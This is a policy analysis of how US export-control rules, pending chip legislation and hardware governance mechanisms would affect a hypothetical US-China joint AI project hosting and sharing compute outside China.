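Most of the controls in the table could stay as they are because they cover making chips, and an AGI project would buy chips rather than make them. Even with chips in China, the partners could leave five of the six layers alone if they bought standard American hardware and the servers came without software that needed its own licence. But American policy has concentrated on the remaining layer since 2022.

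If the project hosted its compute outside China, the need for a licence would depend on the location. A large site in Malaysia, for example, would need one under the remote-access rule to serve Chinese companies, but a site in Texas would not, because a chip that stays in the United States is not an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which they present as a gap that the government could close. While it remains open, Chinese participants could use a project data centre in the United States without any relaxation of the chip rules, though laws on foreign investment and visas would still apply.

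The finished-model design needs no relief, but only because BIS removed model weights from the control list in November. The United States would have to keep them off the list, which amounts to a concession even though it changes no rule. China would also have to run the model on chips it already had or could make. If it could run only a few copies, Beijing would probably ask for hardware, which would return the negotiators to the first design.

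### Why the tools can stay where they are

AI chips are the largest item a joint project needs, and existing factories can make them. A silicon wafer holds about 60 processors the size of the H200's. If half were faulty, 100,000 good ones would take about 3,300 wafers, and TSMC processes well over 100,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines. Even a million chips would take about a third of one month's output. Memory and advanced packaging have been tighter bottlenecks than processors, but suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan are expanding both. New machines in China would not help much in the short run, because a factory needs years to install its tools, tune them and reach good yields.

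A joint project would not require relaxing the controls on chipmaking equipment, wherever the compute is located. If the chips go to China, they arrive finished. If they stay abroad, China does not need a factory to use them over a network. If China receives only the model, it can run the model on hardware it already has.

Releasing chipmaking tools would also be the hardest concession to reverse, so Scher and colleagues set a stricter standard for releasing them than for releasing chips.

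Beijing might still ask for chipmaking tools for political reasons. It has spent heavily on its own chip industry and might make tools a condition of joining, especially if it expected the Americans to cut off the chips later. It might also want to contribute Huawei chips made by SMIC, and better tools would let it contribute more. But the project could accept whatever SMIC can already produce, or buy more chips from TSMC, so Washington could refuse to discuss tools and still offer a workable project.

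### Five ways to grant relief

The narrowest way to relax an export rule is a single licence, which allows one exporter to send a stated quantity of goods to a named buyer. BIS shares the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments. If they disagree, the dispute goes up through interagency committees to the cabinet level and finally to the President. A licence usually lasts four years, and officials can attach conditions to it. Because a presumption of denial is only a starting position, officials could license even B200s for a joint project today without changing the regulations. Every other Chinese buyer would face the same rules as before.

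A licence exception is broader, because any exporter who meets the terms BIS writes into the regulations can ship without applying. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced several exceptions for advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes them as part of a scheme to reward countries and companies that accept security measures. Morrison Foerster reports that the exception for chip manufacturing survived the repeal in November 2026.

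BIS could write an exception for the joint project. Its exception for governments and international bodies already covers items that the International Space Station needs at short notice. But no official reviews a shipment under an exception before it leaves, so an exception would suit a project with trusted partners better than one with China.

BIS can also approve a customer in advance as a "validated end user" and allow repeated shipments to its site. An interagency committee decides who qualifies. In 2024 BIS created a version for data centres, reasoning that some data centres in countries where exports need a licence could be secure enough to hold advanced chips. This could work well for a project data centre in a third country, where the host could admit inspectors and the same building would receive new chips every year. The status can be lost, however. Samsung and SK Hynix used to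 have it for their factories in China, and now they have to renew their licences annually.

BIS can make a wider change by issuing a new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from public notice and comment, and the January 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication. A rule can also grant relief for a fixed time, as when BIS first suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year, according to the Federal Register (2025). BIS signs such rules, but others often make the decision. For example, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule. A joint project would be a presidential initiative, and BIS would probably draft whatever the White House had agreed.

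Congress could also exempt the project from the controls by statute, but at the end of 2026 its members are working on tighter ones.

### What Congress would write into law

The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would all restrict chip exports, are likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the addition of three such measures as a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

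The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders could release the combined text within days. None of the three measures is law yet. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

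The AI Overwatch Act would limit the President's discretion most. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as Nvidia's B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Officials could no longer license B200s for a joint project as an exception. For less powerful chips such as the H200, Congress would get 30 days to block each licence.

That power to block may be weaker than it sounds. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure that the President can veto, so stopping a licence the President wanted would usually take two-thirds of both houses. The delay and publicity might matter more. BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, and under this bill each shipment to the project could become a public argument about arming China.

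The 18-month ban might also expire before it affected any project. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI only in September 2026, and a joint laboratory would probably take longer than 18 months to negotiate. But Congress could extend the ban, and American negotiators would find it harder to promise chips they could not legally deliver.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools made by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. During negotiations, its sponsors dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China, so the companies could still do this work with American permission. The joint project does not need the United States to relax its controls on these tools, so the bill would do it little harm. But by putting the controls into law, the bill would stop the President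 from offering to relax them when bargaining over the project.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This could help a joint project by letting the American side check that chips had not left the agreed site.

The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill, would give the executive more power by adding remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control. The Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address remote access, according to the bill's sponsors (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate has not passed it as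 a separate bill, but Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act includes language, backed by Senator McCormick, on remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under American jurisdiction, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. This definition appears to include chips in Texas. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department could require licences for the one kind of hosting that needs none today. It could also choose not to require them, or grant them to a project that the President supported. According to Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, the department would have to keep congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

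A full joint project would need Congress to act anyway, because only Congress can appropriate the money. A majority willing to fund an AI laboratory shared with China could exempt it from the AI Overwatch Act in the same bill. The chip measures would matter more to a small pilot, which a President could now start with existing funds and a few licences.

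## Could Chinese participants use chips hosted outside China?

Until November 2026, Chinese companies needed a licence to buy American chips but could rent time on them in foreign data centres without limit. Now a data centre outside the United States needs permission from BIS before it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres inside the United States have no such limit. It is unclear whether the limit applies to an international project that includes China, and the answer may depend on how BIS reads the words "to or for".

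### Renting was not exporting

Customers used to be free to rent computing power because of a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter in which BIS explains how it reads its own regulations. BIS concluded that such rentals fell outside the EAR, which define an export as a shipment or transmission of hardware, software or technology. A customer who rents computing time receives none of these, because the chips stay where they are and only data and results travel.

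*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS took a similar view of software. A foreign customer's use of a program on an American server was not an export if the customer could not download the program and received no code, software key or controlled technology.

These opinions left a large gap in the controls once chips became their main target. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. The United States had put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019, so shipping it the same chips would have required a licence.

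In November 2023 BIS closed the ownership part of the gap by extending the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. In the regulation, BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country.

By the spring of 2026 some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied after BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled that BIS's announcement of that decision was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, say the ruling added to the confusion, though it could not force BIS to enforce anything.

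BIS confirmed in its 31 May guidance that the requirement still stood. It also said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of existing data centres did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

The guidance did not cover renting. Over the summer of 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to put its own H100s in Malaysia, but it could lawfully rent H100s there from a Malaysian company.

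### Section 744.24, step by step

The November rule ended that arrangement for large customers. BIS added section 744.24 to the regulations, which makes permission to ship the chips depend on who will use them afterwards. The rule did not reclassify renting as exporting, so the 2009 opinion still stands in a narrower form.

Suppose a data-centre company in Norway orders 2,000 H200s from a server maker in Taiwan. Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips like these, the servers that contain them, and the related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Shipping the chips from Taiwan to Norway is a reexport under American law, because the foreign direct product rule brings TSMC's chips under the EAR.

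The server maker needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

"Significant" means a TPP above 12,000,000. The whole order has a TPP of about 31.7 million, but the limit applies to the chips that Chinese companies can access, so the Norwegian company could rent 500 of them to a Chinese customer (7.9 million) without the server maker needing a licence. Renting out 800 (12.7 million) would exceed the limit.

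It is less certain how BIS would count two Chinese customers with 400 chips each. Morrison Foerster lists the counting method among the main points companies should address in comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. If the Norwegian company gave the Chinese customer 400 chips in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm to train one model, BIS would count 800.

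The requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose the Norwegian company has only European customers for a year and then signs a contract for a Chinese company to use 800 chips. The change of use counts as a transfer even though no chip has moved, so the owner or operator of the data centre needs its own licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American exporter.

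A foreign manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into its own product. Under its *de minimis* allowance, BIS normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. That allowance does not apply here, so a Korean server containing American chips is subject to the same rule as the chips themselves.

BIS judges licence applications under section 744.24 case by case. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, and it gave some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

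Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also makes several "contestable" claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Companies that relied on the advisory opinions may therefore have to defend deals they thought were lawful.

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The threshold works out at about 758 chips for both the H100 and the H200, which calculate at the same speed. Because the threshold is the same in TPP for every generation, an operator that upgrades to newer chips will reach it with far fewer. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, in which each chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of about 40,000. A rack has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so four racks stay just under the threshold and a fifth goes over. Nvidia has announced a training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations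 per second for its next generation, Rubin. That gives a TPP of 140,000 per chip, so a rack of 72 would come to about 10 million.

TPP measures speed, so it doesn't depend on how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one afternoon would exceed 12 million TPP, while one that used 700 of them all year would not.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the scale at which leading American companies were already training models in 2024, has a TPP of about 1.58 billion, or 132 times the threshold. That cluster would reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations in about four months, while 757 H100s would take about 42 years.

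A Chinese company can still train a smaller model of the 2024 generation abroad without anyone needing a section 744.24 licence. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800 chips, which calculate as fast as the H100, so at the same efficiency 757 H100s could repeat the run in about five months.

The allowance could also support a pilot for the joint project. The 757 H200s would fill 94 eight-chip servers, each with enough memory for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 and able to serve many users at once. American and Chinese researchers could use them to test models for dangerous abilities or compare evaluation methods, but not to build a model near the frontier.

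Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have let a company in most countries receive chips with a total TPP of 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. That allowance was for companies without a Chinese parent. The new allowance is almost half as large, which is perhaps surprising because it is for the customers BIS most wants to restrict.

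### An international body with a Chinese member

Any full-scale project would far exceed the threshold, so it matters whether its compute counts as Chinese. Suppose the United States, China and a dozen other countries set up an AI laboratory by treaty in Geneva. It buys 20,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of about 720 million. China pays a fifth of the cost and has a fifth of the votes. Sixty of the 300 researchers are Chinese citizens, who log in to the cluster every day.

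Under section 744.24, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to have a licence if the data centre will supply this compute "to or for" an entity based in China or one whose ultimate parent is based there. The Geneva laboratory is headquartered in Switzerland and belongs to a group of states, none of which controls it. The most natural reading is that it is not a Chinese entity. Its employees' nationality does not change that, just as hiring Chinese programmers does not make a Swiss bank Chinese.

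China's share in the laboratory does not trigger the requirement either. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China, but only to help them find out where a customer's ultimate parent is. The members should still take care over how China holds its share, because the laboratory would have a parent company in China if a Chinese state-owned company held the share and also controlled the laboratory.

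ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is an existing organisation of this type, with both China and the United States among its seven members. If ITER bought 5,000 H200s for its own simulations, the seller would not appear to need a licence under section 744.24, even though Chinese physicists would use the chips.

The location of a project's headquarters can also be an obstacle. A body based in Shanghai would count as headquartered in China, even if China had only a tenth of the votes and all the chips were in Geneva. That would apply to WAICO, which Xi launched in Shanghai, if it is headquartered there.

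The wording is much less clear when Chinese institutions, and not just Chinese employees, are involved. Suppose Alibaba lent the laboratory 20 engineers who stayed on Alibaba's payroll. If they used the cluster for Alibaba's research, the laboratory would be providing compute to Alibaba, and the seller would need a licence if the engineers could use more than 12 million TPP. If they worked only on the laboratory's projects, the answer is less clear, because their employer in China would still gain from whatever they learned.

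The hardest part is interpreting the word "for" in the rule. Suppose no Chinese company logs in, but the laboratory trains a model and gives every member state a copy, and Beijing passes its copy to Chinese companies. One could argue that the chips were used for those companies. The rule's purpose supports this reading, because BIS wants to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models.

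But "for" more plausibly means "on behalf of", as when a Singaporean firm trains a model ordered by a Chinese client. If it covered everyone who benefits from the result, a data centre in Norway that trained a model and published its weights would be providing compute for every company in China that downloaded them, which is far more than BIS can have intended. On the narrower reading, the Geneva laboratory would be working for its members collectively. A laboratory that trained a separate Chinese version of its model, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would have a weaker case for saying so.

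It is also unclear whether the Chinese government itself counts. BIS writes "entity" in its description of the requirement but "companies" in its summary of the rule. A ministry or state laboratory is an entity in ordinary English, but not a company.

Lawyers' summaries of the rule differ on this wording. Wiley describes the test as compute provided "to" an entity headquartered in China and omits "or for". Under that version, the laboratory would easily fall outside the test. Morrison Foerster keeps both words but refers to "customers headquartered in" China. If the test depends on the customer, the laboratory is its own customer and is based in Geneva. Both alerts advise commercial data centres, and neither firm's wording is a considered opinion on treaty organisations.

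BIS could remove the doubt with an advisory opinion, as it did in 2009, or by amending the rule after the comment period. But the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so an exporter might reasonably want to hear from the White House as well. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

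If the United States belonged to the laboratory, this ambiguity wouldn't matter much, because Washington could grant a licence or write an exemption as part of founding it. It would matter more if China and a group of middle powers started a laboratory without the United States. They might rely on the natural reading of the rules, install B200s in Geneva, and then find that BIS disagreed. BIS can also stop a sale without a published rule that clearly covers it. In August 2022, before it had published any AI chip rule, BIS told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell A100s and H100s to China.

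### Where to put the data centre

The host country determines how many licences the project needs. The table applies only if the project is not itself a Chinese entity under the test above.

| Host | Licence to install the chips | Licence to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| Allied or neutral country, such as Japan, the United Kingdom or Switzerland | No | Yes, case by case |
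| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless an American-headquartered company receives them | Yes, case by case |
| Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, case by case |

The United States is the easiest place to host the chips under American law. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", but it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

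This advantage might not last, because the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips in the United States. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, sponsors of the Senate version include Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, so the idea would probably survive a change of majority.

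Beijing would find the United States the hardest host to accept. American officials would decide on visas, an American court could order the laboratory to hand over its records, and the president could close it in a day. Chinese scientists have worked in American laboratories under such conditions for decades, but on projects that neither government considered decisive for national power.

Hosting the chips in an allied or neutral country would give Beijing some protection. Washington could refuse to license new chips and spare parts, but it could not shut down a cluster in Switzerland, for example, without the Swiss government's help. A frontier cluster needs a steady supply of replacements, so the protection might last little longer than one training run.

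The host country would also take a risk. In the November rule, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a worse status in the export-control system. The Commerce Secretary can also add a country to the group of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A Swiss or Norwegian government would want a written American commitment before it let Chinese companies use the site.

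China would also face a licence requirement if it joined an existing project late, as Forethought's plan allows. If the founders already ran a cluster in Japan when China bought in, giving Chinese companies access would be a change of use, and the operator would need a licence for chips it already had. The United States could therefore keep Chinese companies off a site in another country even if the other members had voted to let them in, and even if it had left the project.

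The five countries newly subject to licensing are less attractive as places to host chips than they were a month ago. BIS added them because it sees a higher risk there that chips will be passed on to buyers who could not get a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) links the rule to concern over Megaspeed, a company that made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

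A treaty organisation in Singapore would have no American headquarters, so it would need a licence to install the chips even if no Chinese institution used them. It could avoid this requirement by letting an American cloud company own the machines and report the shipments. The cloud company would still need a licence under section 744.24 to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

Singapore is on good terms with both the United States and China, and Malaysia already has large data centres, so either might still suit Beijing best. The Gulf states can offer money and electricity, but chip exports to them need licences for a different reason, because BIS has long required them for advanced chips going to countries on its missile-technology list.

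The prohibitions on military, missile and drone uses apply whichever country hosts the project, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A licence for a joint project would probably also require the same screening of remote users that BIS demands for chips sold to China.

For a project that included the United States, a neutral European country looks like the best compromise. Hosting the chips there would need at most one kind of licence, which BIS would judge case by case, and China would not have to put its share of the work in the United States.

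### Is hosting a good compromise?

Hosting chips outside China fits the American controls better than shipping them there. Officials presume they will deny a license to send a B200 to Shanghai, but they decide case by case when a Chinese company wants to use a B200 in Oslo. A president who supported the project would not have to change the rules or defend selling top chips to China. Inspectors could also count chips in one building much more easily than they could trace them around a country.

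Chinese companies have also shown that they want this kind of access by paying for it, and the American side has commercial reasons to sell it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes. Before the rule, the American Action Forum, a think tank, argued that closing gaps in the controls, including remote access, could unintentionally hold back innovation. A licensed project would keep some Chinese customers using American hardware while BIS monitored how they used it.

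The main objection in Washington is that training a model abroad does not make it weaker, and the November rule rests on this point. If Chinese companies can use 20,000 B200s for six months, they can do about the same training run in Oslo as in Shanghai. The difference is that the United States keeps control of the hardware afterwards. That has some value because the chips could also train the next model, but hosting them abroad makes less difference than the distance suggests.

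Hosted compute could also free Chinese chips for other work. If a Chinese company moved its frontier training to the project, it could use its Huawei chips at home for other purposes, including work for the military. A licence for the project can control only what happens on the project's machines. The size of this effect depends on whether China would have attempted the same training at home. If its companies lack the chips to do it, there is less capacity to free.

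Beijing's main worry would be losing access to the chips. Chinese companies rented chips for years under an American legal opinion that BIS had reaffirmed, and then BIS gave their suppliers 90 days to get a licence. Chinese negotiators could reasonably assume that a licence for the joint project would last only as long as American politics favoured it. A treaty might help, but the United States has withdrawn from treaties before.

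The two governments would also prefer different uses of hosted chips, and each one's preference would leave the other with most of the risk. China would be safest using the chips for training. A training run lasts months, and if China received the weights at the end, it would keep the benefit after losing access to the chips. The United States would be safest if Chinese participants only ran a finished model on the chips and never received its weights, because inference goes on for as long as anyone uses the model and the United States could cut it off at any time.

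## How could the partners pool compute without shipping chips to China?

China could help pay for a cluster outside China in return for time on the chips, use of a finished model, or a copy of the model. The partners could share control of such a cluster today, but only by relying on operators, inspectors and staff who can cut the power, because chips that enforce an agreement by themselves are years away. Securing a share that China would need every day is harder.

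### What China could put in

Money is the easiest contribution to value because the partners need only agree on a currency and an exchange rate. Paying in stages would give China some leverage because it could withhold the next instalment, although it could not recover what the project had already spent. It would lose that leverage if it paid in advance.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot send that power to a cluster in Norway. It would have to supply transformers, turbines, batteries and construction crews instead. The partners could value these at what the host would otherwise have paid, which might be well above what they cost China. A power station is hard to take back, although its maker can withhold spare parts. Washington might reject some of the equipment, because American officials worry about hidden remote access in Chinese-made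 grid hardware.

Huawei's Ascend chips could stay in China and run the project's finished models there. TPP would be a poor way to value them because it measures only arithmetic, and slow memory or weak software can make a chip much slower. A fairer measure would be how much text the project's own model produces per hour on them. Because the chips would stay in China, Beijing could withdraw them at any time. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. An American partner would therefore need clearance before counting them towards China's share.

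The partners could use a common salary scale to credit each government for its researchers, so that an engineer counts the same whichever government pays. Beijing could call its researchers home, but the project would keep the methods they had taught their colleagues.

Data is harder to price, because it is valuable only if the project doesn't already have it. The partners could train two small models, one with the Chinese data and one without, and estimate how much more compute the second would need to match the first. China's credit would be the cost of that compute. China could stop sending updates later, but the project would keep the data it had already copied.

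ITER, the international fusion project, already does this kind of accounting. Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members bear 9.1 per cent each. ITER receives nine-tenths of all contributions as finished components, systems or buildings. It values them in its own currency, the ITER Unit of Account, so that a member's credit does not change with wages or exchange rates. Forethought's draft treaty would also let members make their contributions in goods or services.

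When members pay in kind, each depends on the others' factories. In its accounts for 2024, ITER (2025) credited China with 10.5 per cent of everything delivered so far and the United States with 6.1 per cent, although the two owe equal shares. An AI project would also need to let credit for contributed chips expire. A fusion magnet should last as long as the reactor, but an AI chip loses most of its value within a few years. Otherwise, a government that contributed early could hold a large share of a cluster made up mostly of other members' newer chips.

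### Sharing control of the cluster

Data-centre operators already divide clusters among customers. Scheduling software assigns each job specific chips for a set time, and billing records show how many chip-hours each customer has used. Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and judged that both the records and the operator's power to suspend a customer are usable now. A project could hire a neutral operator to allocate each member's time job by job and share the records with every member.

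The members would also want to know what each job was for. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise a job. Until someone does, the members would probably have to station their own engineers alongside the operator's staff.

**Kill switches.** A switch for a whole site can be as simple as a circuit breaker that someone from each government can reach. Forethought wants the leaders of all nine founding members to have access to one. Giving more people access makes accidental or spiteful shutdowns more likely. If ten members each independently had a 2 per cent chance of using the switch in a given year, the cluster would have an 18 per cent chance of being stopped that year. More importantly, a switch would let China stop everyone's work but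 would not keep China's own work running.

Researchers have proposed building off-switches into the chips themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, each of which blocks an essential operation unless it receives an up-to-date authorisation. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 of them would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. No chip the project could buy contains these circuits. Nvidia wrote in December 2025 that its GPUs, the processors it sells for AI, contain no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking.

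**Metered licences.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of work. The chip then slows down or stops until its operator obtains another key. The project could use such keys to divide the cluster. If China paid for 30 per cent, it would receive keys for 30 per cent of the year's operations. If it received them all in January, and the chips accepted every key already issued, the other members could not cancel its share in June without physically interfering with the machines.

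That would be valuable to Beijing, but it needs a counter that the operator cannot alter. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers its counters the weakest basis for metering because the operator can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread.

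**Split weights.** The partners could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key into pieces, so that several members would have to combine theirs to unlock the weights. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. Forethought would require pieces from two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. If China became a tenth holder under the same rule, seven would have to agree. China could not unlock the weights alone or stop the other nine from unlocking them. To have a veto, China would need a piece that every combination had to include.

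This protects a stored file, but chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines then might copy the weights. The main proposed remedy is confidential computing, which shields data inside a protected part of the chip. The H100 supports it, but Ansari found that it could not yet cover the hundreds or thousands of chips used in frontier training. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

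**Joint approval of training runs.** Another proposal, listed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* as a future chip feature, would let a large training run start only after the required parties had signed it cryptographically. Ansari calls this speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond. A government could then delay a run by not responding.

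The partners could check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a challenge and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai to a server in Zurich would take at least 60 milliseconds. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and quotes a cost below $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make another chip answer in the original's place, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

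Nvidia's monitoring service, Nvidia Fleet Intelligence, shows customers their chips by site and, on Blackwell and Rubin chips, verifies that nobody has tampered with the configuration. The service is voluntary and cannot change anything on the machines. The Chip Security Act could make some form of location check compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee approved in March leaves the method to the Commerce Department, and periodic audits would satisfy it. The bill would not require a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, though Foster plans a stricter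 bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

Inspectors can count the chips in a single building, so for a hosted project, location reports would mainly help with spare parts and with sites spread over several countries. China may also dislike the technology. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

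**Chips that enforce rules.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining most of these functions in a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor could limit how much training the chip did or check the chip's location, and a group of states could control changes to the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version for checking location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

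*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a less hopeful assessment, describing the hardware security problems as severe and unsolved. A state that owned the chips could assign its best engineers to break their security. Hosting makes this risk easier to manage because guards and cameras can keep every member's engineers away from the hardware, so the chips don't have to resist an attacker who has physical possession of them.

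### One million chips, with China paying 30 per cent

Suppose the project wants computing power equal to one million H100s. It could get this from about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in 5,500 racks that would draw roughly 700 megawatts before cooling. Assume that the hardware and buildings cost $30 billion, of which China pays $9 billion, that all the chips are outside China, and that the American government has licensed the arrangement. A license is needed because China's share alone is about 400 times the November 2026 threshold.

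| How the partners count China's 30 per cent | What China gets in a year | Where the chips stand | What China keeps if it loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | The whole cluster for 110 days | One large site, or a few with very fast links | The weights of models it has already trained and taken home |
| Inference capacity | Constant use of 300,000 H100-equivalents | Any number of smaller sites | Only the results of work already done |
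| Finished models | A full copy of each model the project completes | The project's chips abroad; China's own chips at home to run the copies | Every model already delivered |

At half its top speed, the cluster would need about 12 days for 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan. China could do nine such runs in its 110 days, or one run nine times larger. But if each partner trained its own models, the project would do little more than provide computing time, and each side would have to worry about what the other was building. Dividing training time would suit a joint project better if the partners trained one base model together and used their separate time to adapt it.

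A share of inference would let China run copies of the model. If each copy needed 16 H100-equivalents and handled 50 tasks at a time, China's 300,000 chips could handle about 940,000 tasks at once. The equal split that Goldstein and Salib want would give China 500,000 chips, so the other partners would have to give it the use of 200,000 they had paid for, worth $6 billion at the same prices. The project would also need chips for its own training, and if that took half the cluster, China's 30 per cent of the rest would be 150,000.

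If China's return is the finished models, it would get the same files whether it paid for 5 per cent of the project or 50. A larger contribution would therefore have to buy something else as well, such as votes on what to train, a version adapted to Chinese needs, or a larger share of the profits. China would also need its own chips to run the models. Huawei's Ascend 910C does a little over three-quarters as much arithmetic as an H100, so China would need nearly 400,000 of them to match 300,000 H100s on paper, and probably more in practice.

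Beijing would prefer to have the weights and Washington would rather not share them, so the partners could combine two of these returns, for example by giving China inference access to the newest model and a copy of an older one.

### Would Beijing count hosted compute as its own?

Chinese hospitals, factories and ministries might come to depend on those 940,000 tasks, which the host government or the operator could stop in an afternoon. ITER's members do not face this risk, because they take home experimental results and intellectual property, and none of them relies on France for a daily service. In a crisis, even an equal split would leave China with only what it could run at home.

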